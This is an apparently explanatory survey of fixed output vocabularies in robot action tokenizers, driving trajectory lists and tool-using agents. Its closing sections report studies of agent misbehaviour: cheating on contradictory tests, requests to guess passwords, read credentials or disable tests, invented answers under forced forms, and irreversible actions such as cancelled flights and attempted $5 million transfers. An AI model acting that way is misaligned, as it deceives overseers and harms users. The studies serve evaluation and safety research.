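Chen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error. When the policy emits exactly the tokens the encoder would have chosen, the only error is the tokenizer's reconstruction error. When it emits the tokens of a similar action that would also work, such as gripping a cup slightly further to the left, the result is usually acceptable. Any other tokens may decode to an action far from the right one.

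The average error J can be written as

J = E₌ + (1 − p)·M

Here E₌ is the contribution from exact matches, p is the probability of an exact match, and M is the average error when the tokens differ. Training the tokenizer reduces E₌. Training the policy raises p, because for sampled tokens 1 − p is at most the policy's training loss. Neither kind of training limits M directly, because changing the decoder's output only for token sequences that never occur in the training data leaves both losses the same. The error on those sequences can then become as large as the decoder's range allows.

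At least 96.2% of the policies' predictions differed from the encoder's tokens, except in two cases where the tokenizer had collapsed to just two token sequences. Many of the sequences that were absent from the training data were useful. When Chen and colleagues allowed the policies to emit only sequences from the training data, average success on the three Robomimic tasks fell by 15 to 20 percentage points. A policy trained on demonstrations can therefore produce usable motions whose token sequences do not appear in those demonstrations.

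### Better tokens and better labels

Chen and colleagues' method, ProAct, changes tokenizer training in two ways. The first makes the encoder learn different features of the motion at more similar rates, so it more often gives similar actions the same tokens. The second replaces some tokens with nearby ones and trains the tokenizer to reconstruct the original motion, much as Qiu and colleagues did with images. This reduces the damage when a policy picks a slightly wrong token.

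The number of tokens and the vocabulary size stayed the same, but average success in simulation rose by 10.4 points when the robot carried out four steps per chunk and by 11.3 points with eight. For a pretrained vision-language model, the average rose from 26.2% to 48.1%. On a real arm that stacked blocks and hung up cups, the average gain was 36.7 points. Reconstructions became slightly less accurate. The first change made the tokens about 11% easier to predict, measured by the policy's loss, but raised the reconstruction error by 7%.

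ProAct did not help every tokenizer. On RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, one tokenizer's average success rate over three tasks fell from 48.0% to 23.3%. Most configurations had only one training run, so the average gains are more reliable than any single comparison. ProAct also has to be applied before the tokenizer is frozen, so it cannot help a developer who can change only the upstream model.

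Such a developer could also use TOAST. In FAST-style vocabularies, several token sequences usually decode to identical actions, just as a language model can write "cat" with one token or three. Ordinary training always uses the same sequence for a given motion. TOAST randomly picks one of up to 64 each time, choosing likelier sequences more often, so the model learns the motion instead of a particular division into tokens.

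Shirai and colleagues found that random spellings raised success on LIBERO only slightly, from 90.9% to 91.4%, when they used all of the training data. With a sixteenth of the data, success rose from 36.0% to 42.8%. On four tasks with a real robot arm, average success rose by 15.8 points to 50.8%. The vocabulary and decoder were the same with and without random spellings, so all of these gains came from a better choice of tokens.

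### A codebook fitted to the wrong data

Choosing better tokens may not repair every failure, and the clearest example is in the set-up of the same study. Shirai and colleagues first trained a VQ-VLA tokenizer only on DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations, and used it for LIBERO. The tokenizer reconstructed LIBERO's motions poorly, and a policy trained to predict its tokens succeeded in 0% of attempts. After they retrained the tokenizer on both datasets, a policy with the same number of tokens succeeded in 82.8%.

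The capacity was 64 bits in both cases, so the failure came from what the codewords represented. A learned codebook places its codewords near its training data, and its decoder learns to produce only motions like those in the data. FAST is less sensitive to the choice of data because its cosine transform is fixed and its vocabulary starts from individual rounded coefficients, so changing the data mainly changes how many tokens a motion needs. With a vocabulary built only from DROID, FAST reached 92.4% on LIBERO.

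A score of 0% does not prove that no suitable tokens existed, because the encoder may have selected the wrong codewords when others could have worked. Shirai and colleagues mention the failure only in passing, and they report neither the reconstruction error nor a search for better tokens. Still, more demonstrations would be unlikely to help, because supervised fine-tuning would keep using the same encoder's labels. Replaying LIBERO's demonstrations through the tokenizer would have revealed the problem before policy training.

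A similar score can have a different cause. Yang and colleagues left one LIBERO task out of training, and all six of their main policies failed it in all 50 attempts. Three of those policies used the cosine transform, which can describe smooth motions from any task, so the tokens were probably adequate and the policies had not learned what to do. Training on the missing task might well fix this kind of failure with the same tokenizer.

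### Reinforcement learning with frozen action tokens

Reinforcement learning suits token policies because a softmax gives the exact probability of every token. As with image generators, training needs no gradient through the decoder, and it needs no model of the robot's physics either. Let xₜ be the state of the robot and its surroundings at step t, sₜ the tokens that the policy emits and g the frozen decoder. The probability of a whole attempt is

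p(attempt) = p(x₁) · Πₜ π(sₜ|xₜ) · p(xₜ₊₁|xₜ, g(sₜ))

The trainable weights affect only π. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the terms for the decoder and the physics disappear from the gradient:

∇log p(attempt) = Σₜ ∇log π(sₜ|xₜ)

Multiplying this by the reward and averaging over attempts gives the direction of the update. The robot can therefore learn from a simple signal, such as whether the cup ended up on the shelf, without anyone working out how each token affected the cup.

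*dVLA-RL* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as widely used for models with discrete action tokens, and extends it to models that fill in a chunk's tokens over several rounds instead of from left to right. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) surveys the main methods. SimpleVLA-RL scores whole attempts and uses a variant of GRPO. VLA-RL uses PPO, an older algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. iRe-VLA alternates reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning to stabilize training.

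The survey also cites a comparison in which reinforcement learning did better than supervised fine-tuning when robots faced unfamiliar objects, textures and surroundings. A robot that fails because a table has a new colour usually needs the same kinds of movement as before. The vocabulary already contains tokens for those movements, so the policy only has to learn to choose them in the new setting.

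Reinforcement learning can in principle also produce behaviour that no demonstration contains. Cao and Xie's limit on imitation does not apply to training with rewards. If every demonstration lifts a cup and carries it to its place, a policy with 256 bins per dimension can still emit the tokens for pushing the cup along the table, and training will make pushing more common if it works better. This is less certain with a learned codebook, because its decoder may combine familiar tokens into a push or may never have learned anything similar.

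As with text and images, a policy can learn from a pass-or-fail reward only if it sometimes succeeds, and the policy with the DROID-only tokenizer never succeeded. Rewards for partial progress, which several of the surveyed methods use, can help if the robot can at least get closer to the goal.

*ExToken* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning also tends to narrow a robot policy to a few ways of acting, and that varied attempts matter more for efficient learning than a larger number of attempts. The method gives the policy an extra input token that represents a style of behaviour found in human demonstrations. Different tokens lead to different attempts, and a selector learns which token suits each starting situation. The action vocabulary does not have to change, so the robot tries more of the behaviours it could already produce.

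None of this removes the distortion floor. If the nearest tokens place a pin slightly to either side of its hole, reinforcement learning cannot add a token in between. It may still find another strategy, such as pressing the pin lightly against the surface and sliding it until it drops in.

### Corrections added after the decoder

A developer can get around a coarse vocabulary without changing the tokenizer by adding a small continuous correction to the decoded action:

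a = g(s) + c(x)

Here c is a trainable network that takes the current state x as input. VQ-BeT, a policy with a learned codebook, predicts such an offset along with its tokens. In a residual policy, the main model stays frozen and reinforcement learning trains only the correction.

If the correction can have any direction and a length of up to ρ, a target whose distortion floor was δ now has a floor of

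max(0, δ − ρ)

Suppose the codewords place a robot's hand at points 1 cm apart along a line. A correction of up to 5 mm in either direction can then reach every point between them, so the tokens only need to specify the approximate motion.

The effect is even greater in an unstable system. In the earlier example, where the state doubles at every step, the three actions −D, 0 and D could keep the state within D/2 of zero but could not generally make it settle at zero. With a correction of up to D/2, the controller can produce any action between −D and D, so it can cancel the doubled state exactly and reach zero in one step.

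The correction also avoids the capacity limit, because it depends directly on the state as well as on the tokens. In this respect it resembles the hidden states that Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS passes to its speech decoder. Post-training can add new actions, since the set of possible actions depends on the weights of the correction network. If ρ is small, though, every new action stays close to one that the frozen decoder could already produce.

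There is little direct evidence on how well corrections work for trained token policies. *RL Token* (2026) tested a residual policy on a real robot, but the frozen model produced continuous actions rather than tokens. The residual policy, which added a scaled correction to one step of the frozen model's prediction, did poorly. So did another method that chose single actions. *RL Token* attributes the weak results to working one step at a time instead of in chunks. The robot ran at 50 steps per second, so a single correction had little time to visibly affect the task. Correcting a whole chunk might work better.

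DSRL, another method in the same comparison, learns which noise to feed into the frozen model and uses the model's output unchanged. This is closer to choosing tokens for a frozen decoder, because the robot can carry out only actions the frozen model can generate.

A small correction cannot make up for a badly chosen token. If the tokens move the hand to the wrong side of a cup, shifting it by 5 mm will not let it grip the cup, so the upstream model has to learn to choose a different motion.

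## Driving planners that choose from a fixed list of trajectories

Some driving planners, unlike the robot policies above, have so few possible outputs that a developer can check them all. They store a few thousand trajectories, each a few seconds long, score them all against the current camera images and drive the highest-scoring one. The output is a single token, so the reachable set is the list of stored trajectories.

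The planner in *AXE* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) chooses from a list of 8,192 trajectories. Each one gives the car's position and heading every tenth of a second for four seconds, and a controller steers the car along it. The planner cannot make a tight U-turn or a multi-point turn, however its scorer is trained, because the list contains no such manoeuvre. It can also drive through a red light, because its training labels ignore traffic lights. Better labels could fix this fault, since a list taken from ordinary driving almost certainly includes trajectories that brake to a stop.

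These planners usually choose a new trajectory before the current four-second one ends, so a longer drive can join the beginnings of many listed trajectories into new routes. But if every listed trajectory moves forward, no combination of them can produce a multi-point turn, which requires reversing.

### How developers build the list

Developers usually cut recordings of human driving into segments of equal length and pick a small set to represent them. K-means clustering chooses K entries aₖ that minimize the total squared distance from the recorded trajectories xᵢ to their nearest entries:

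Σᵢ minₖ ‖xᵢ − aₖ‖²

Each entry is the average of the recordings closest to it. Farthest-point sampling instead starts with one recording and repeatedly adds the recording farthest from those already chosen.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 recordings and describes each by how far the car moved sideways in two seconds. In 400 the car went straight, in 300 it moved 1 m to the right, and in 299 it moved 1 m to the left. In the last one the driver swerved 4 m to the right to avoid a crash. The planner's list has room for three trajectories.

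| Method | Entries | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | −1 m, 0 m, 1.01 m | 0.006 m | 2.99 m |
| Farthest-point sampling | −1 m, 0 m, 4 m | 0.30 m | 1 m |

K-means puts the swerve in the same cluster as the 300 small moves to the right, where it shifts the average by a centimetre. If the car later has to move 3 m to the right to avoid a pedestrian, the k-means planner has no trajectory for it. Giving the swerve its own entry would force two groups of hundreds of moves to share one, and the total squared error would rise from about 9 to about 171. Farthest-point sampling starts at 0 m and picks the swerve next, but then has no entry for one of the common small moves.

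Farthest-point sampling also guarantees that the largest error is at most twice the smallest possible with K entries. If the worst-covered recording is a distance r from its nearest entry, then that recording and the K entries are K + 1 points that all lie at least r apart. Any other list of K entries would have to cover two of these points with the same entry, which must be at least r/2 from one of them. However, the method also uses entries on oddities, including recording errors.

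Lim and colleagues use a version of k-means that splits a cluster only if both new clusters have at least five trajectories. They add mirror images of the recordings because turns and lane changes are rare, but a swerve that appears only four times still cannot have its own entry in the list.

### The best listed trajectory in each scene

Because the list is short, a developer can simulate every entry in a scene and find the best one. NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recorded drives, scores a trajectory with

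q = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

Here NC stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for keeping a safe time to collision and C for comfort. A crash or a departure from the road can reduce the whole score to zero. Scores are out of 100, and the planner's average over all scenes cannot exceed the average score of the best entry in each scene. Like the distortion floor, this ceiling does not depend on training. Calculating it on training scenes takes little extra computation, since teams such as Lim and colleagues already simulate all 8,192 entries in each scene to produce training labels.

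In *DriveSuprim*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2025) published figures that come close to such a ceiling. They had a planner rank the trajectories, then took the one with the best true score among the planner's top choices.

| Choices considered | Score | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 (the planner's own choice) | 91.9 | 86.5 |
| Best of top 4 | 94.5 | 89.6 |
| Best of top 16 | 96.1 | 92.0 |
| Best of top 256 | 98.7 | 97.1 |
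| Human driver | 94.8 | 87.5 |

The whole list has 8,192 entries, so its best possible score is at least 98.7. The planner lost 8.1 points, at most 1.3 because of the list's limits and at least 6.8 because of poor choices. Yao and colleagues' finished planner, which rescores the most promising candidates with a second network, reached 93.5, at least 5.2 points below the best possible score. The best of the top 256 also averaged 100, after rounding, on both avoiding collisions and staying on the road, so the list contained a safe trajectory in nearly all of the roughly 12,000 test scenes.

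Better training could not recover all of those points. Finding the best trajectory requires simulating each one against what the other cars went on to do, which a planner can only guess. The best listed trajectories outscored human drivers by making more progress. Yao and colleagues write that these trajectories were also safer, but in their own figures the human drivers scored 100 on collisions, road-keeping and time to collision.

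NAVSIM is also a mild test. *S2Planner* (2026) explains that NAVSIM simulates a single four-second plan while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, whatever the planner's car does. Only 8% of the human trajectories in NAVSIM turn by more than 30 degrees. The best possible average score from a list can be very high on such scenes even if the list lacks a rare emergency swerve.

### What training achieves with the list fixed

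*DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained planners to choose from a fixed list of 8,192 trajectories produced by k-means clustering. The planners followed their top choice without adjusting it, so any improvement had to come from choosing better trajectories from the list.

A planner trained only to imitate human drivers scored 82.5 on NAVSIM. Imitation penalizes a trajectory for its distance from the human one, so stopping a metre too late counts the same as stopping a metre too early, although only the late stop may hit the car in front. Shang and colleagues then trained the planner to match a distribution that also includes the simulated score q:

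p(a) = Sim(a)^0.1 · q(a) / Z

Sim(a) is larger for trajectories closer to the human one, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. A trajectory that crashes has a q of zero, so its target probability is zero even if it closely matches the human one. Using these target probabilities raised the score to 88.8.

Preference optimization came last. For each scene, the method draws 1,024 trajectories from the planner. The preferred one, w, has the highest p. The rejected one, l, is the most human-like of those with a q below 0.3. The loss is

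−log σ( β·[ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] )

where π is the planner's current probability, π₀ its probability before this stage, σ the logistic function and β a constant. The loss falls as w gains probability relative to l. The final score was 90.0, compared with 89.3 when the rejected trajectory was simply the one with the lowest p. Dangerous trajectories that resemble human driving apparently teach the planner more than obviously bad ones.

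Planners using the same list scored from 82.5 to 90.0. Most of the gain came from better labels in the initial training, and post-training in the strict sense added 1.2 points. If this list is about as good as the one Yao and colleagues tested, most of the remaining 10 points also depend on which trajectories the planner chooses from it.

Reinforcement learning also works with a fixed list. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) uses it to train a planner without human demonstrations. Lim and colleagues fine-tuned their planner over about 31,000 simulated drives, with a penalty for departing from the original planner's probabilities. This penalty is easy to compute exactly because the list has only 256 candidates, whereas for a language model it has to be estimated from samples. Lim and colleagues do not report how much the fine-tuning improved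 the driving.

### Longer lists

In *SparseDriveV2*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) retrained an established planner, Hydra-MDP, with trajectory lists of different lengths. Its score on NAVSIM's second version, which adds criteria such as obeying traffic lights, rose from 85.02 with 1,024 trajectories to 86.78 with 8,192 and 87.35 with 16,384. Each doubling added between 0.45 and 0.78 points. Training with 32,768 trajectories exceeded the memory of a 48-gigabyte processor.

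Sun and colleagues conclude that existing lists cover the possible manoeuvres too thinly. This need not contradict Yao and colleagues' ceiling, because a longer list can help even when a shorter one already contains an excellent trajectory. The longer list places more good trajectories around the best one, so a slightly wrong choice does less harm, and it gives the scorer more examples to train on.

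To get a much longer list without storing it, Sun and colleagues keep 1,024 paths and 256 speed profiles separately. A path gives the shape of the route without any timing, and a speed profile gives the average speed in each half-second. The planner combines them by working out how far the car has travelled after t intervals of length Δ:

sₜ = Δ·(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₜ)

With speeds of 10, 8, 6 and 4 metres per second, the car is 5, 9, 12 and 14 m along the path after successive half-seconds. Any path can be combined with any speed profile, which gives 262,144 trajectories. The planner can now choose a swerve with hard braking even if no recorded driver combined them. K-means builds both lists, though, so a rare path can still be lost, as in the example above.

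Scoring every combination would be too slow, so the planner first scores paths and speed profiles separately, narrows them to 20 of each in two rounds, and fully scores only the remaining 400 combinations. This design reached 92.0 on the original NAVSIM and 90.1 on the second version. On the second version, the score fell to 88.7 with 512 paths and 128 speed profiles, a quarter as many trajectories, and to 87.7 with the full lists but a simpler scoring network. Better scoring therefore contributed more than the longer lists.

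### When the list holds only starting points

Some planners adjust the chosen trajectory before driving it, much like the continuous corrections to robot actions described earlier. These planners can drive trajectories that aren't on the list, so experiments on list length mean something different for them.

In *AnchorVLA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model picks from a list of paths and a list of speed profiles, and a second network adjusts the most promising entries. With 100 entries per list, the adjustment typically changed a path by less than 1% and a speed profile by about 13%. The paper compares three list lengths. Errors in the table are distances between the expert's trajectory and the closest of the model's six top-ranked entries, before adjustment.

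| Entries per list | Path error | Speed-profile error | Closest path ranked first | Closest speed profile ranked first | Successful drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 m | 0.74 m | 92.8% | 80.9% | 74.4% |
| 100 | 0.13 m | 0.60 m | 91.0% | 79.0% | 77.3% |
| 200 | 0.11 m | 0.50 m | 88.1% | 73.4% | 73.6% |

Longer lists fit the expert's driving more closely, but the model found the closest entry less often. A miss matters less in a longer list, though, because neighbouring entries are more alike. Liu and colleagues choose 100 entries as the best compromise. The evidence for that exact number is weak, because the drop from 77.3% to 73.6% is only 8 of the benchmark's 220 routes.

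In *DriveAnchor*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) also treat listed trajectories as starting points. A decoder adjusts every trajectory to the scene, and a selector then picks which one to drive. They repeated reward fine-tuning for each list length, so every list had the same chance to benefit from training. They measured long-horizon collisions as the share of all adjusted trajectories, before selection, that would hit a fixed obstacle or the edge of the road within eight seconds. Lengthening a farthest-point list from 100 to 2,398 trajectories cut this share from 0.54% to 0.28%.

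Fine-tuning did not fully make up for the short list, though 100 trajectories may still have been enough for safe driving, since more than 99% of the adjusted ones were already free of such collisions. The reason for the shortfall is unclear because the fine-tuning method also uses the list to choose which changes to try, shifting each output towards or away from its 16 nearest entries. Fine-tuning had a larger effect than list length. With all 2,398 trajectories, it cut the same collision rate from 3.06% to 0.28%.

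K-means did slightly better than farthest-point sampling with 100 trajectories (0.47%), and the two were about equal with 500 or more. A short farthest-point list probably contains more extreme manoeuvres, which are more likely to hit something. The measure counts only bad trajectories, so it would not show that a rare swerve was missing. Yan and colleagues warn that their list may cover rare manoeuvres poorly and suggest extending it.

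### Adding trajectories after training

A developer can extend a trajectory list more easily than an image codebook. An image generator identifies a token only by its index number, but these scorers take a trajectory's coordinates as input, so they can score trajectories that were not on the list. *Look Only Where You Plan for Real-Time End-to-End Urban Driving* (2026) adds three newly generated trajectories per scene to a list of 8,192 without changing the scorer.

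The scores may be unreliable for unfamiliar trajectories. *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (2025) tries to prevent this by training the planner on 16,384 trajectories, with a random half removed at a time. When driving, the planner chooses from a list of 8,192.

*Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) searches for trajectories outside the fixed list without changing any weights. It starts from the planner's choice and samples 64 variations in acceleration and turning rate. It keeps the 8 that score best, samples again around those, and repeats this 100 times. On a set of difficult scenes, Hydra-MDP's score rose from 40.9 to 49.7, and those of two other list-based planners rose from 45.4 to 51.7 and from 48.1 to 49.2.

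The search worked only with a scorer trained on freely generated trajectories. With scorers trained on a fixed list, the search made the driving worse because it found trajectories that those scorers rated too highly. *DriveTTO* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which a search finds a useful plan outside the list but the scorer rates it too low.

Xu and colleagues argue that these planners are often limited more by the available trajectories than by the scorer, and they cite the finding that ideal selection from a list can beat a human driver. That finding suggests the opposite, because the list must already have contained excellent trajectories. Their own results are better evidence, but their search also replaced each planner's scorer with one from a stronger planner that scored 54.6 on the same scenes without search. They report that re-ranking a planner's original candidates with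 the new scorer can lower the score, so the new trajectories probably did help. Simulating every listed trajectory in those difficult scenes would show how much of the gain was already available on the list.

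## Agents that act through a fixed set of tools

A software agent is a language model that operates other software through a program called a harness. The model writes a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments. The harness passes the call to the software behind the tool and returns the result. The tool list is therefore an output vocabulary, and the software behind the tools is the decoder. The model can write any text, but only text that the harness recognizes as a call affects that software. If an agent has tools for finding and booking flights but none for cancelling them, training cannot enable it to cancel a booking, though it can still write "I have cancelled your flight".

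### Forms without a right answer

A company's software might file every complaint under billing, delivery or returns, even when a customer writes about a privacy breach. Developers often enforce such output formats with constrained decoding. *ExtractBench* (2026) explains that the model's provider compiles the format's definition into a grammar that restricts which tokens are valid at each step. Masking the other tokens scales up the probabilities of the valid ones in proportion.

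Suppose each answer is a single token, and the unconstrained model would write "none of these" with a probability of 97%, "returns" with 1.5%, "billing" with 1% and "delivery" with 0.5%. Under the constraint, the probabilities of the last three become 50%, 33% and 17%. The company most likely receives "returns", and that answer doesn't show that "none of these" had a probability of 97%.

Training can shift these three probabilities, but they always sum to 1. Rewarding only right answers would teach the model nothing, as with an unreachable word in an image. If the reward reflects how much harm each mistake does, training can make the least harmful mistake more common, but the right answer remains impossible unless the form changes.

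A model's confidence is a poor indicator of whether the correct option is missing. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) removed every correct choice from lists and measured models' confidence in the choices they made. Mean confidence was 0.49 to 0.71 on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and 0.74 to 0.87 on two other datasets. When the lists also included "none of the above", models chose it 93% to 100% of the time if the wrong choices were random, but less often if they were plausible.

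In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) measured how often models invent an answer when only the response format changes. In one test, thirteen models read a social media post that showed 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply. They described the public's reaction in prose, in a form that accepted "insufficient evidence", or in a form that required an answer in every field. The table shows how often six of the models invented a reaction.

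| Model | Prose | Form with "insufficient evidence" | Form with required answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 is the clearest evidence that a form can make a model invent a reaction, because it almost always answered honestly in the other two formats. The form explains much less about the nine open-weight models, which already invented a reaction in 65% to 100% of their prose answers.

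In this test the form was requested only in the prompt, so models could depart from it. Haiku did so in all 40 trials, explaining in prose why it could not fill in the fields honestly. Constrained decoding would have blocked that explanation. When Usman used constrained decoding to enforce the form on five small open-weight models, they invented answers in 98% to 100% of trials.

Making "insufficient evidence" a valid answer under constrained decoding did not help these five models. In about 200 trials, none of them used it for the public's sentiment, the main themes or a typical reaction. They used it 12 times for the level of controversy, so they could produce it. Training might correct their failure to choose this answer, but it could not have added the option to the original form, which lacked it.

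A free-text field can also let a model avoid inventing an answer. In a second test, GPT-5.5 filled in a form about a customer's call that nobody had transcribed. In all 20 trials, it invented the customer's mood, which it had to pick from a list. It never invented the required quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in that field.

### When abstaining is an option

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct answer from 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions and let models reply ABSTAIN. Models lost a point for a wrong choice and none for abstaining. Nine models still chose a wrong answer in 9.9% to 52.2% of their valid responses, even though the instructions told them to abstain if no option was right.

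Lack of mathematical knowledge explains only part of this. GPT-5 chose a wrong option in 10.2% of cases even on questions it had answered correctly every time in the original test.

The wording of the instructions mattered more than the size of the penalty for a wrong choice. Raising the penalty from half a point to two points made little difference. Telling Gemini 3.0 Flash explicitly that there might be no valid option, without changing the options, reduced its rate of wrong choices from 31.2% to 9.1% on questions it had reliably solved before.

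### Adding a tool for escalation

Agents face a similar choice when they cannot finish a task. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, ImpasseBench, by adding faults to the computer environment for 102 solvable programming repairs. Some faults, such as a read-only disk, required outside help. Others prevented the agent from testing its repair, or disappeared after a retry. In one condition, the reported bug did not exist.

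Each agent had three tools: `bash` for running commands, `edit_file` for changing code and `task_complete` for ending the run. In half of the runs, it also had `escalate_to_human` and instructions on when to use it. This tool ended the run and filed a ticket describing the problem. Eight models produced 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps each.

For each persistent fault, the researchers defined what an agent had to observe to have sufficient evidence of the problem. For example, if the administrator owned the source folder, the agent had to have an edit refused and also either inspect the folder's ownership or fail to change its permissions.

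When outside help was necessary, agents without the escalation tool had sufficient evidence in 98.6% of runs, after about 7.5 steps on average. They then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls, and 34.0% of runs continued until they hit a limit, either the 80-step budget or three replies in a row without a tool call. With the escalation tool, agents made an average of 17.5 more calls, and 6.7% of runs hit a limit.

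The tool also reduced undesired requests, such as guessing an administrator's password, reading protected credentials or disabling tests. The share of runs with such a request after sufficient evidence fell from 3.89% (about 166 runs) to 0.68% (29 runs). Gemini 3.5 Flash accounted for 24 of those 29, and Claude Haiku 4.5 for the other five.

The effect varied greatly between models:

| Model | Runs that filed a ticket | Change in runs that hit a limit (points) | Change in calls after sufficient evidence |
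|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 82.0% | −73.3 | −45.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.9% | −64.6 | −30.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.7% | −40.0 | −42.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.0% | −36.6 | −30.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 0.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.8% | 0.0 | −6.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 49.4% | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 19.7% | −0.6 | −0.9 |

The two Qwen models used the escalation tool least, but they had rarely run out of steps without it. They usually called `task_complete` and marked their work as unverified, which the benchmark also accepted as an appropriate ending when the tool was unavailable.

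The tool also led to some premature handoffs. In ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent escalated without making a repair, although the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. Terra's success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, a net loss of about 13 repairs out of 204, so its nine premature handoffs can't explain the whole drop.

### Adding a quit action

In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave agents a way to quit risky tasks. They tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks involving tools such as bank accounts, medical records and smart locks. The user's instructions were harmless but left out important details. For example, one user asked the agent to give Alice Smith access for a delivery without making clear which Alice Smith they meant.

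The study compared three prompts. The baseline did not mention quitting. The "simple quit" prompt told the agent it could quit at any time, and the "specified quit" prompt said it must quit if, for example, it could not rule out negative consequences. Another language model scored each run for safety and helpfulness on scales from 0 to 3.

The specified prompt raised safety by 0.40 on average and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The simple prompt raised safety by only 0.17, with almost no effect on helpfulness. Responses again varied between models:

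| Model | Safety, baseline | Safety, specified quit | Helpfulness, baseline | Helpfulness, specified quit | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0% |

Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of its tasks without becoming less helpful. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest this is because agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. All of the tasks were designed to be risky, so the study does not show how often the same prompt would make agents abandon ordinary work.

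### Did the new option make stopping possible?

In both studies, the agents could stop and explain why even without the new option, so its effect does not show that they had been unable to stop. ImpasseBench agents could call `task_complete`, mark the work as unverified and describe the problem. Chen and colleagues included this ending so that agents could not be persisting simply because they had no way to report failure. Even without the escalation tool, agents stopped within ten steps of sufficient evidence in 20.3% of runs.

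The quit action added even less, because agents quit by writing "Final Answer" followed by an explanation, which the baseline agents could also do. Bonagiri and colleagues call the two functionally equivalent. In both studies, the intervention drew attention to stopping and gave permission for it, but agents could already stop.

Neither study separates the effect of the option from the effect of the instructions. ImpasseBench introduced the tool and its instructions together, and had no condition in which similar instructions encouraged agents to stop with `task_complete`. In the quitting study, more than half of the safety gain appeared only when the prompt also included instructions on when to quit. Quitting added no new action, so even the gain from the simple prompt came from its wording.

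Instructions alone can have effects this large. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave agents programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written specification, so an agent could pass only by cheating. On one set of tasks, changing the prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. The strictest prompt told the agent to stop and explain if the tests were flawed.

Zhong and colleagues also tried an abort option on a harder set of tasks, where the prompt was already strict. Agents could end the run by submitting the text `flag_for_human_intervention`. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. The option gave agents a new ability to stop early. Without it, the harness required a fixed number of turns and reported each failed submission back to the agent, although the agent could always submit an honest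 solution that failed the tests.

A second ImpasseBench experiment shows more clearly how a tool can make a new result reachable. In the main experiment, calling `escalate_to_human` only ended the run. In the second, it triggered a script that removed the fault, so the agent could continue. If a folder was truly locked, no other permitted command could have led to a finished repair, but escalation now could. The tool had the same name in both experiments, but its effect depended on the software behind it.

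That experiment used only Qwen3-Coder 30B, the model that had escalated least. Chen and colleagues added a monitor to the harness that detected signs of a persistent fault, reminded the agent to review what work it could still do, and offered a partly completed ticket. Accepted escalations rose from 16.3% to 42.5% of runs with persistent faults, and successful repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. The model had the escalation tool in both conditions, so this gain came from using an available option more often.

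None of these experiments trained a model. Since agents could already stop, supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning might also teach them to stop at the right time. Chen and colleagues recorded when agents had enough evidence, and suggest using those records to reward well-timed stops.

### Stopping at the right time

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks in *AGENTABSTAIN*, because a test made up only of impossible tasks would give a high score to an agent that always stops. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and decline or ask for clarification in the other, which differs by a single change to the request, the tools or the environment. An agent earns credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

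The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right. On average, models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should do and correctly declined 59.1% of those they should decline. If the two abilities were independent, models would get about 48% of pairs right (0.806 × 0.591). The actual average was 45.7%, which suggests that being good at tasks does little to help a model recognize when to decline one.

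Models were best at recognizing that they lacked a necessary tool (67% of pairs correct) and worst at noticing conflicting evidence (28%). On tasks where the problem appeared only while the agent was working, 74% of failures came after a tool had returned the information that should have made the agent stop.

Timing matters because some actions are irreversible. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the user's rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three others tried to transfer $5 million when they should have declined, and the software behind the tool blocked the transfer only because the simulated account did not contain enough money.

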